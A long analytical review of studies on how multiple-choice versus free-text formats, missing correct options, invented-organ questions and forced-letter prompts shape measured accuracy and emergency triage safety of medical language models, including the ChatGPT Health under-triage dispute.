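A sample of 25 is small, and is compatible with a judge that is wrong in up to about 11% of its rejections. Since the judge rejected about half of all answers, mistakes at that rate would account for 5 to 6 points of the fall. The reviewer also saw the judge's verdict and reasoning before rating them, which makes agreement more likely.

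More importantly, reviewers can agree that an answer doesn't match the key even when it is medically correct. If the key is CRISPR and a model names zinc finger nucleases, which are also a gene-editing tool, the judge is right to mark a mismatch. The review can therefore show that the judge followed its instructions, but not that the questions were fair.

The table shows how four of the studies dealt with these problems. None of the four corrected its scores for guessing.

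| Study | Same questions in both formats? | Screening for questions that need options | Handling of less specific answers | Human check of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nananukul and Kejriwal | Yes | None reported | Judge compares the answer with the key | One veterinarian, 50 verdicts |
| *ROUNDS* | Yes | Diagnosis questions only | Judge picks the matching option | Two physicians, 70 answers |
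| Lasik and colleagues | Yes | Only questions answerable from their text | Experts and judge sometimes disagreed | Medical experts, 743 answers |
| Bazoge | No | Not needed, as examiners wrote them as open questions | Partial credit on a 10-point scale | None reported |

### How much of the fall is missing ability?

Blind guessing can account for about 6 of the 31 points that scores fell in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study when the options were removed. Losing those points does not reflect a loss of ability, because the models had only guessed the answers. At most, the other 25 or so points, four fifths of the fall, could reflect answers the models could pick from a list but not produce without one.

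The minimum could be much lower. If 29% of the questions needed their options, as in the licensing exam experiment, and the models never matched the answer key on them, those questions would account for about 22 more points, leaving only 3. This is an extreme case, because a model will often give the expected answer even to a loosely worded question.

The results from *ROUNDS* suggest a figure in between. If all its questions had four options, guessing would explain nearly 8 of the 20 points lost, leaving about 12, or about two fifths of the 31-point fall that Nananukul and Kejriwal found. This estimate is rough because the two studies have only two models in common, and it is probably too low because the judge in *ROUNDS* was lenient. Still, it seems a better guide to what the models cannot do than the full 31 points.

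People also do worse without options, so some of that loss may not be specific to models. The models in FreeMedQA lost 17 points more than people did, but all three are several generations old. Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test people without the options, so it isn't clear whether current models still lose more than a doctor would.

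## Whether models answer from the case or from the options

Removing the options makes a question harder for anyone, so the fall in score doesn't show how a model chose its answer when the options were given. It may have worked out the answer from the patient's case and then looked for it in the list, or it may have picked whichever option looked most like a correct exam answer. Several teams have tried to distinguish between these by keeping the multiple-choice format and changing the options or the subject matter.

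### When the correct answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A test-taker who reasons from the case should reach the same answer as before, see that it is not listed and choose the new option. A clinician checked the altered questions and found the new option correct in 68. Six models then answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

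| Model | Original question | Correct answer replaced | Net loss, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 6 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 26 |

These figures come from the paper's table; its text pairs the losses of 18, 23 and 25 with the three middle models differently. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar answer patterns, because both versions of a question require the same clinical reasoning. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest losses.

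One objection is that the altered question is a different task. A candidate answers the original by choosing the best option, but the new version requires deciding that every remaining option is wrong, and NBME's distractors need not be wholly wrong. If Guillain-Barré syndrome is removed from the options for the man with weak limbs, someone who picks myasthenia gravis as the most likely disease still listed may have understood the case. The clinician's check removed 32 of the study's 100 questions, which should have included the worst of these.

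People might also do worse on such questions, because exams have taught them to expect the right answer among the options. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), who ran a similar test, concede in *Context Matching is not Reasoning* that people would answer inconsistently if "none of the above" were added to a list that still included the correct answer. Bedi's team tested no people, so we don't know how much doctors' scores would also fall.

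### The same change on 2026 models

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) is the closest rerun, with 100 MedQA questions and four newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 92% to 82%, GPT-5.5 from 94% to 88%, Grok 4.3 from 96% to 89%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96% to 94%. These falls are much smaller than most of those in 2025, but the models could reason at length and were warned in the prompt that one option might be that the answer wasn't listed. A run on 300 questions gave similar results. The models did worse on MedMCQA's short questions, choosing a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time.

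The problem is still large when models answer without written reasoning. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 23 model configurations answer 2,382 questions this way. Replacing the correct answer with "none of the above" lowered the scores of 21 configurations. Gemma 4 31B fell from 82.3% to 65.9%, and the medical model Baichuan-M3 fell from 72.1% to 51.1%.

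Du and colleagues also looked only at questions that each model had originally answered correctly. Gemma 4 31B got only 70.5% of these right after the change. Its original score was 82% with four options per question, so blind guessing would account for only about 7 in every 100 of its correct answers, but it lost nearly 30. A lack of medical knowledge therefore can't be the main reason its score fell.

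Gemma also doesn't seem to depend much on the options' letters or positions. Across all 15 datasets in the study, relabeling the options with different symbols changed 3.5% of its answers, and reordering them changed 6.3%. Its overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in either case.

The wording of the escape option matters more. The hardest questions in Guo, Yan and colleagues' *CLEAR* (2026) came from the Clinical Challenges in the medical journal *JAMA*, which are based on real cases. When these questions offered three wrong diagnoses or treatments and no correct one, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. It chose the escape option in only 25% of cases when it read "I don't know", and in 20% when it read "I need assistance". A careful doctor would prefer any of the three phrases to a treatment that is wrong for the patient, although "I don't know" is arguably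 inaccurate for a model that is sure the listed options are wrong.

Warning models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), the prompt said that there might be no valid option and that a wrong pick would lose a point. Depending on the model, between 9.9% and 52.2% of answers were still wrong picks. Models made some of these picks on questions they reliably solved when the correct option was included.

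In all these tests, the escape option is always correct in the altered questions, so a model that chose it every time would score 100% on them without reading a case. A fair test would mix in questions where "none of the above" replaces a wrong option, so that choosing it loses the point. Du and colleagues came close to this by adding an "abstain" option to lists that still held the correct answer. Gemma chose it only 4.2% of the time, so it seldom chooses an escape option wrongly, though it often misses one that is correct.

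### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tried to create a test that medical knowledge would not help models answer, instead of changing the options. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex, with its own hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote four-option questions from it, 488 in total. They then translated the questions into French.

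None of the test-takers saw the textbooks, so someone reasoning honestly would have little to go on and should score not much above 25%. Two physicians each scored 27% on 100 of the English questions. The models averaged 63.8%.

So the models were getting information from somewhere, most likely from the way the questions were written. To write a question, a language model takes the correct answer from its textbook and makes up three wrong ones. That may leave a difference in style that another language model can detect but a doctor can't. Griot and colleagues shuffled the options and found that DeepSeek-V3, which they studied more closely, did not favor longer or shorter ones. They also used two writers, which guards against the quirks of either, but both were language models, and one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, also took the test.

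Their follow-up suggests that such clues explain a good deal of the model's accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.1% on the full questions and 46.5% when it saw only the options, so it could get about 21 of the 45 points by which it beat chance without reading the question. Its written reasoning sometimes justified choosing an option on the grounds that very specific answers are often correct in exams.

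The other 24 points depended on the question, and some may reflect sensible inference. "Glianorexiditis" sounds like an inflammation, and DeepSeek-V3 applied knowledge of real autoimmune diseases to it, sometimes wrongly. The physicians could have done the same, but they reported mostly guessing.

Models that did better on MedQA also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions (*R*² = 0.60). This could mean that exam technique also raises scores on ordinary medical exams, but general ability could explain the link equally well. Stronger evidence comes from two small models with extra medical training, which beat their base model on the English questions but not on the French ones. That training included multiple-choice questions but nothing about the Glianorex, so it probably taught them something about how exam questions work.

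The benchmark shows that language models can exploit clues in questions written by other language models, but not how many such clues human examiners leave in their questions. Griot and colleagues suggest that a better test of this would use real medical knowledge published after the models' training ended.

### Seven versions of the same question

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents seven versions of each of 3,154 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, a general exam benchmark. One version is the original. The others move the correct option to position D, remove the option letters, use Roman numerals instead of letters, ask for the three wrong options, replace the correct option with "None of the provided options", or ask for a free-text answer. A test-taker who reasons from the case should reach the same conclusion in all seven.

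The team scored this with two measures. For *n* questions,

ReAcc = (number answered correctly in all seven versions) / *n*

ReCon = (number answered the same way in all seven versions, right or wrong) / *n*.

GPT-5-mini did best of the 11 models. Its accuracy averaged 84.4% across the versions, but its ReAcc was 58.0% and its ReCon 62.8%. Medical training did not make models more reliable. The medically trained MedGemma 4B averaged 52.1% accuracy, with a ReAcc of 3.3% and a ReCon of 6.2%.

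These measures are so strict that a model with an independent 95% chance of being right on each of the seven versions would have a ReAcc of 0.95⁷, or about 70%, even if it didn't rely on surface patterns. The team ran each version only once, so the results don't show how often a model would change its answer if asked the same question again.

ReAcc also can't be higher than the score on the hardest version, which for every size of model was the one with "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini got about 64% of the questions right in that version, compared with around 90% in the original. Most of GPT-5-mini's apparent unreliability therefore comes from the same weakness that Bedi and colleagues found, not from letters, numerals or positions.

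Surprisingly, three small medical models, Llama3-Med42 8B, MediPhi and MedGemma 4B, scored higher in free text (70% to 72%) than on the original multiple-choice questions (about 63% to 65%). Cocchieri and colleagues think the wrong options mislead small models. This is possible, but MedGemma 4B scored 40 points lower without options in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study.

Grading probably explains much of this contradiction. In ReMedQA, one model matched each free-text answer to the closest of the four original options, rather than comparing it directly with the key. If no option fitted, a second model judged whether the answer was medically correct anyway. Both steps can give a vague answer credit. People agreed with 95.5% of the matches in a sample, but a similar judge in *ROUNDS* was too lenient. The finding that small models do better without options needs testing with a stricter grader before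 anyone relies on it.

### Answering without the question

Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the question and showed three of their best models only the options. A test-taker who relies on the case should then score no better than 25%, the score expected by chance, but the models usually scored 40% to 50%. They may have noticed that one option was worded differently from the rest, or inferred the question from the options, which Nananukul and Kejriwal's models could do for up to about a quarter of questions.

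ReAcc was below 10% in this test. With the question hidden, nothing in the prompt indicates that the correct option is missing, so a model can hardly be expected to choose "None of the provided options". The design itself therefore leads to a low ReAcc, and the result is not the proof of fragile shortcuts that the team takes it to be.

Afrasyab tried a less drastic version, which deleted the patient's story but kept the final question and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". On MedQA, the four models chose that option 80% to 90% of the time, so current models mostly detect that the case is missing when they are allowed to decline. On MedMCQA, they chose a different answer 86% to 92% of the time, but Afrasyab attributes this to the questions, which are short and often answerable without any story.

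### Harder versions of the Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues altered about 26,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, including some in English. They made four kinds of change:

- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations, such as "1, 3 and 4". The altered version drops the combinations, and the model has to list every true statement itself.
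- Some have an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The altered version removes it, and the model has to select both C and D.
- In others, "None of the answers is correct" replaces the correct option.
- The rest become free-text questions.

A candidate who judges each statement on its merits should cope with all of these changes, though without the help the combinations gave. The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost about 30 points on average across the three changes that keep fixed answers. On the free-text questions, scored separately, it averaged 63%.

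The table gives results for the English version of the final exam for medical graduates.

| Model | List the true statements | Select all correct answers | "None of the answers is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 83.5% to 63.0% | 82.1% to 51.2% | 89.0% to 57.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% to 48.6% | 69.8% to 58.0% | 82.6% to 14.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.1% to 13.7% | 66.7% to 24.7% | 76.4% to 14.5% |
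| MediPhi | 46.3% to 26.6% | 45.1% to 28.4% | 63.5% to 20.1% |

Lost luck would account for only about 4 of the 20 points that Qwen3.5-122B lost on the statement questions.

The lack of reasoning may explain more. The team limited replies to the permitted letters or numbers where it could, so the models could not work through the options in writing. Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.1% here when the correct answer was missing, but 43% in Bedi's test, where it reasoned step by step. The two tests used different questions, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Guo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved models' scores at rejecting a list of wrong options by an average of 2.4 to 8.5 points, depending on the benchmark.

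MediPhi's results show why the missing-answer test needs a control. On the Polish version of the same exam, its score rose from 33.5% to 61.0% when the correct answer was removed, because it tended to choose "None of the answers is correct", which was now the right choice on every question.

Even on the unaltered exams, scores depended on how the questions were presented. An earlier prompt had included a sample answer, which models tended to copy. When the team removed the sample and restricted the replies, Meditron3-70B's average on the same questions rose from 16.8% to 55.8%. The study included no flagship commercial models, which may be less affected by such changes.

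### Several correct answers, and four chances to be wrong

Ran, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Error Direction of Large Language Models on Medical Multiple-Response Questions*, tested five leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used questions from ten years of China's entrance exam for postgraduate clinical medicine, in Chinese and English. The models got 96.75% of the single-answer questions right but only 84.23% of the 300 questions with several correct answers, where they had to select every correct option and no others.

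Most of this apparent weakness arises because a question with several correct answers requires four separate judgments, one for each option. The models made 541 mistakes in 12,000 such judgments, so they were right about 95.5% of the time. If the judgments are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 0.955⁴, or 83%, which is almost exactly what the models scored. They judged single options about as accurately as they answered ordinary questions.

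Models wrongly selected 6.7% of the incorrect options but left out only 3.6% of the correct ones. Ran and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to over-select, which fits the reluctance to reject a list. But about 70% of the options in these questions were correct, so including an option when in doubt is a sound guess, and such guessing could produce the same tendency.

### Surface patterns or a harder task?

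Most of these experiments can't show whether models are matching patterns, or are reasoning but find it harder to reject four options than to compare them. Either should lower scores when the familiar answer is removed. Du used only questions already answered correctly, which rules out ignorance as the main cause but doesn't separate the two explanations.

Hiding the question separates them, because making a task harder cannot push a score above chance. The models' scores of 40% to 50% on options alone must therefore come from the options. Most of these questions come from human exams, so a language model's writing style can't explain the scores. These results are better evidence than the Glianorex questions of how models behave on real benchmarks.

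Clues in the answer options seem to add only modestly to a strong model's score. Suppose a model scores 90% on four-option questions and uses clues only when it doesn't know the answer. If clues alone would give it 45%, it knows about 82% of the answers. If it had to guess at random instead, it would need to know about 87% to get the same score. The clues would therefore make up for not knowing about 5% of the answers. They would help a weak model more, because it would need them more often. This estimate would be too low if models also follow clues on questions they could have worked out from the case.

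The strongest models, then, seem to get most of their correct answers from the case. Their difficulty when the right option is missing looks more like a separate weakness, which longer reasoning and a clear warning reduce but do not eliminate. It still matters, because a doctor's shortlist may well omit the patient's disease. Giving doctors the altered questions, with "none of the above" correct in only some of them, would show whether they share this weakness.

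## Whether a forced letter changes the advice: the emergency triage dispute

Critics of fixed-answer tests usually expect the options to raise a model's score, and defenders reply that models rank in roughly the same order with or without them. A 2026 dispute over emergency triage produced a third position, that the answer format can raise or lower a score. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found that on one set of cases some models did far worse when forced to answer with a letter than when answering in free text, and on another set they did better.

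The dispute is about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including advice on how soon to see a doctor. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people were using it every day, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Its advice goes directly to patients, so no clinician can catch an error first.

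### 960 answers from ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They gave ChatGPT Health each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion (such as that it was nothing serious), and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

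ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The prompt also required a confidence score and an explanation of up to 150 words. The model had to use only the information in the message and pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

Three physicians set the answer key from clinical guidelines, with high agreement (Fleiss' kappa 0.90). Half the vignettes had one correct level, and the rest had two neighboring levels that both counted as correct. On those with one correct level, ChatGPT Health was right 35% of the time when the key was A, 93% for B, 77% for C and 48% for D. It answered C in 33 of the 64 emergency responses, which is the 51.6% under-triage rate that made the study famous.

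### Two patients behind the headline

Those 64 answers come from only four vignettes about two patients. One is a 36-year-old man with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using his inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who has diabetic ketoacidosis, the acid build-up that Sam's students were asked to test for. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for each vignette.

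| Emergency vignette | Answers under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The 16 variants of each vignette are also nearly the same question, so the effective sample is much smaller than 64. One of the journal's reviewers likewise wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the model was not really being stress tested 960 times if the variations hardly affected its answers.

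The same reviewer had questioned the small number of emergencies, so the team tested four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate to 33 of 192, or 17%. Ramaswamy and colleagues report the two sets separately because they think the product recognizes classic emergencies but misses those that depend on how an illness is progressing. That is a reasonable interpretation of results from two patients, but the "more than half of emergencies" figure depends on which emergencies the team chose.

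The key also scores C differently across vignettes. It accepts either C or D for suspected appendicitis and for bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. On vignettes of this kind, ChatGPT Health chose C 73% of the time and was marked correct. It also tended to choose C for asthma, where the key accepts only D.

The answer key looks well founded for the asthma patient with test results. His blood carbon dioxide is slightly high, his oxygen is low and his peak flow (how fast he can breathe out) is 62% of his best. The supplement cites asthma guidelines under which these findings indicate impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health identified some of the signs but discounted them because he could still speak in full sentences. In one variant, its explanation called his condition "unstable" and in need of "prompt treatment", yet the letter it chose allowed him to wait two days.

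### Why the team forced a letter

Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the format so that anyone could read the result without interpreting it. In the *Peer Review File*, they add that it reduces subjective judgment after the fact and that earlier evaluations used similar formats. They also needed identical prompts because differences in writing style could have hidden the effects of race, sex and the other factors.

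The reviewer had suggested letting the model answer in its own words and mapping its replies onto the four levels. The team did not do this or test any other wording of the prompt. Instead, it acknowledged in the article that a model in conversation might give hedged advice covering several possibilities, which a single letter cannot capture.

The team also argues that its test was easy in one respect, because the vignettes are complete and well organized, whereas real people leave things out. It reasons that a product that fails on clean information is unlikely to do better on messy information. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Medical Economics objected that the test was unlike normal use, because ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt.

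Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes a comparison of formats. The first version of the replication, from March 2026, did include one, and its title attributed the triage failures to the format, "not model capability". The current version's title reads "not only model capability", because the team's second experiment contradicted part of the first. Ramaswamy's published defense predates both versions.

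### The same asthma case with and without letters

In their first study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five models on 17 new scenarios written by language models under a physician's direction. Under exam-style instructions, including the forced letter, the models chose the right triage level 63.6% of the time. When the team sent patient-style messages without these instructions and two model judges converted the replies to letters, the models were right 70.1% of the time.

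That 6.4-point gain is hard to attribute to the letter because the team removed several instructions at once. A narrower experiment kept the description of an asthma attack fixed and changed only the answer format. Each model answered 25 times in each format, and the table shows how often it chose emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
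| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Judged by their letter answers alone, three of these models missed a dangerous asthma attack at least three times in four, but they never missed it in free text. None of the other restrictions, including the ban on questions and the word limit, had a comparable effect when tested one at a time.

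This is still only one case, and its wording also affected the answers. When the team replaced the organized description with a very short message from the patient, all five models chose emergency care in each of their five runs, even with a forced letter. With a longer patient-style message, Claude Opus 4.6 failed all five times. So the forced letter caused errors only with certain combinations of description and model.

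### The original cases in four formats

The second study used the original 60 vignettes, in the basic variant with no outside opinion and no barrier to care. The team rewrote each one as a message a patient might send, keeping every fact. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. Six models answered both wordings, both with a letter and in free text. Each combination of wording and answer format had two runs, for 720 answers, except free text on the original wording, which had one run.

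An answer counted as accurate if it fell within the range the key allowed. The last column covers only the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

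On the patient-style messages, models scored nearly six points higher when they had to answer with a letter than when they answered in free text, and they under-triaged less than half as many emergencies. The 50% under-triage rate in the last row is almost the same as the rate in *Nature Medicine*, but it comes from free text, the format that critics of forced letters would have recommended.

The differences in overall accuracy are small. They are also less certain than their *p*-values suggest (0.02 for the gap between the first and last rows), because the tests treat 360 combinations of model and case as independent observations, although there are only 60 vignettes and these come in pairs. Removing the letter from the original wording made no significant difference overall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 9 points lower with patient-style free text than with the original prompt, but three of the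 six models stayed within a point.

The format matters in the emergencies. This table gives the number of answers, out of 12, that sent the patient to the emergency department. Where there are two numbers, the two model judges disagreed.

| Emergency vignette | Original wording, letter | Patient-style, letter | Patient-style, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
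| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 12 | 3 or 6 |
| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 12 | 7 or 8 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If the answer key is right, the asthma case with symptoms only is a failure in every format. Without that case, the under-triage rate would be zero in the letter formats and 33% in patient-style free text.

Free text improved the advice for the asthma patient in the first study but not in the second. The two studies described different patients with the same diagnosis, and the results may have differed because the first team's scenario sounded more alarming. Its ketoacidosis scenario certainly did. That patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, while the patient in the original vignette is thirsty, slightly nauseated and able to keep water down.

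Instructions can change the results as much as the answer format does. In a single further run, the team told the models to act as an experienced clinician, to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs attention, and to return one of four named levels with a reason. Compared with patient-style free text, GPT-5.3 Instant rose from 74.2% to 90.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 80.8% to 66.7%.

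### How "go to the emergency department if" becomes a C

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage on the four emergencies was a C. None told the patient to stay at home or wait for weeks. For the ketoacidosis patient described only by his symptoms, the answers typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that he should check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them.

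The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingency advice. The main recommendation here is to be seen today. The scale has no level for "today" between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("go to the ER now"), so the judge chooses C. The key for this vignette is D, so the answer counts as a missed emergency.

A patient who followed the advice would end up somewhere else, depending on what he found.

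| What the patient finds | What the advice tells him to do | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| High glucose or ketones | Go to the emergency department | D |
| He has no way to check | Go to the emergency department | D |
| Normal readings | Be seen today | Between C and D |

In the version of this vignette with test results, his glucose is 320 mg/dL and his blood ketones are about seven times the upper limit of normal. If he has the same readings here, both paths lead to the emergency department. The advice fails only if he doesn't follow it, for instance if he stops reading at "be seen today" and books an evening appointment. Only studies with real users can measure that risk.

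By the team's count, 60% of the 720 patient-style free-text answers made moving to more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included at least one direct question to the patient. On the four emergencies, 34 of 48 answers were conditional. The overall share of conditional answers was also 60% when the models answered the original wording in free text, so the patient-style language did not cause the conditions. These figures come from keyword searches and are approximate.

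The likely reason is that the vignettes omit facts needed for the decision, particularly in the symptoms-only versions. A doctor on the telephone would ask for the glucose reading before deciding. When the user can reply, a model can ask too, or it can give advice for each possible answer. The original prompt did not allow questions, and a single letter could not express conditional advice. Even so, some of ChatGPT Health's explanations included such advice. In one case, itChose C but also told the ketoacidosis patient to seek emergency care sooner if he kept vomiting.

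Because the scale has no level for "today", the results depend heavily on the judge. When the six models answered the original wording of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette in free text, one judge classed one of the six answers as an emergency referral, and the other classed five of the same six that way. Across all four emergencies in this format, the first judge found under-triage in 11 of 24 answers and the second found it in 6.

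### Was C the wrong answer?

To check the judges, a physician on the team labeled 24 answers without seeing the judges' labels. The team had deliberately included many difficult cases in the sample, and could compare labels on 23 of the answers. The physician agreed with at least one judge on 14 of those 23 and with both on only 4.

The team then returned to 15 disputed answers and asked the physician two separate questions. The first was what the model had literally recommended, and the physician agreed with at least one judge every time. The second was what the patient should have done, and the physician chose a level within the answer key's range for only 6 of the 15. The judges had therefore mostly understood the answers, and most of the disagreement was with the key. The physician rated 20 of the 23 answers as safe, and judged that the two sampled answers to the disputed emergencies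 recommended C and that this was appropriate.

This matters most for asthma. The physician did not accept that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four doses from his inhaler must go to the emergency department. If C is an acceptable answer for that patient, 28 of the 33 errors in the *Nature Medicine* study were not errors.

One physician's opinion should not outweigh those of three who worked from published guidelines, especially when that physician belongs to the team disputing the result. The objection is also much stronger for the symptoms-only version of the vignette than for the version with test results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that Ramaswamy's team made the symptoms-only vignettes by deleting the test results and keeping the label. That removed the carbon dioxide and oxygen readings, which are much of the evidence that this man's breathing is failing.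 When the readings were included, all six models in the replication chose D every time they had to give a letter.

### Advice and scoring changed together

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the difference between formats comes from the advice and how much from the scoring. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so a model that chose D when forced to pick a letter may have given different advice in free text. The scoring also differed, since a program read the letters directly while two judges read the prose.

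Parts of the paper go further than this allows. The discussion calls the letter and the prose "identical advice" scored in two ways, which the experiment did not establish. A model that can write "go if your ketones are high" can leave the decision open. If it has to choose a single letter, it must weigh a possible wasted trip against a possible death, and D is the cautious choice. On this explanation, requiring a letter changed the decision itself, much as the treatment threshold would predict. Asking a model for its plan and then for a letter in the same conversation would help separate the two explanations.

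The replication also leaves much of the original finding unchallenged. The team could not test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia, so the effect of the format on that product is unknown. With the original prompt and the asthma vignette that included test results, ChatGPT Health answered C in 13 of 16 variants, including the basic one. The six models in the replication answered the basic variant with D in all 12 runs. The format was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. At the time, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5-mini, which may have been less capable than the models in the replication.

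The 16.7% rate could also be too low, because it leaves out the variants in which a friend or relative gives an opinion. In the first study, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 all 16 variants of the symptoms-only ketoacidosis vignette, with the original prompt. It recommended emergency care in all 8 variants without such an opinion but in only 1 of the 8 with one. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16.

Newer models still differ on the same questions with the same scoring. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three on questions about breathing problems. On the high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. These rates cannot be compared directly with the 51.6% because the cases are different, but the gaps between the models suggest that capability matters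 as well as format.

### Looking inside three small models

If the format changes the answer, the model might understand the patient's case differently when it expects to give a letter, or it might understand the case equally well but make a mistake in converting that understanding into a letter. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B) to find out which happens. They used the same 60 vignettes, with an earlier set of patient-style rewrites.

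A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token it processes. The list for the last token of the prompt determines the first word of the reply, which in the forced format is the letter. The team used two main tools to find out what information these numbers contain.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents each list with a small number of active "features" out of many thousands. A feature often responds to one recognizable kind of content, such as words about blood tests. For each model, the team picked three features that respond to medical text and rarely to anything else.

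A linear probe is a simpler method that predicts a fact about the case from a weighted sum of the numbers. Here, the fact is whether the key includes the emergency department. The team trained the probe on 59 cases, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every case. The probe's score, the ROC-AUC, is the probability that it ranks a random emergency case above a random non-emergency case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

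| Model | Case text, letter format | Case text, free-text format | Just before the reply, letter format | Just before the reply, free-text format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The probe identified the urgency of a case almost perfectly from the case text in both formats. The signal was weaker just before the reply, and in Qwen it was gone. The drop was statistically significant for Gemma 12B and Qwen but not for Gemma 4B.

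Similarly, in all 60 cases, the medical features were active while the model read about the patient and inactive when it chose the letter. In the two Gemma models, features that respond mainly to the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the traceable direct influence on the letters. For Gemma 12B, the team also used a tool that describes a model's internal state in words. Its descriptions were mainly about a medical question at the end of the patient's message, and mainly about a quiz with lettered options after the answer instructions.

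Fraile Navarro and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem arises when the model turns its interpretation of the case into an answer. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because these models process text from left to right and the instruction to give a letter comes after the case. That instruction can't affect a model's numbers for the case text, so they are bound to be virtually the same in both formats. The team acknowledges that the design guarantees some of the similarity.

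The table also shows about the same weakening just before the reply in free text as with a forced letter. In free text, however, a model can write several sentences about the patient before choosing a triage level, while a forced letter is the first word of its reply. This difference may be more important, but the probes did not follow the model through its written answer.

### Opposite effects, shuffled letters and deferred answers

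The format had opposite effects on these models. The table shows their accuracy on the patient-style messages, including a test in which the team assigned the four levels to different letters, so that "See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" might be A, B or D. The team ran all 23 alternative arrangements on every case.

| Model | Letter, usual order | Letter, shuffled | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
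| Gemma 3 4B | 55% | 70% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 73% | 68% |

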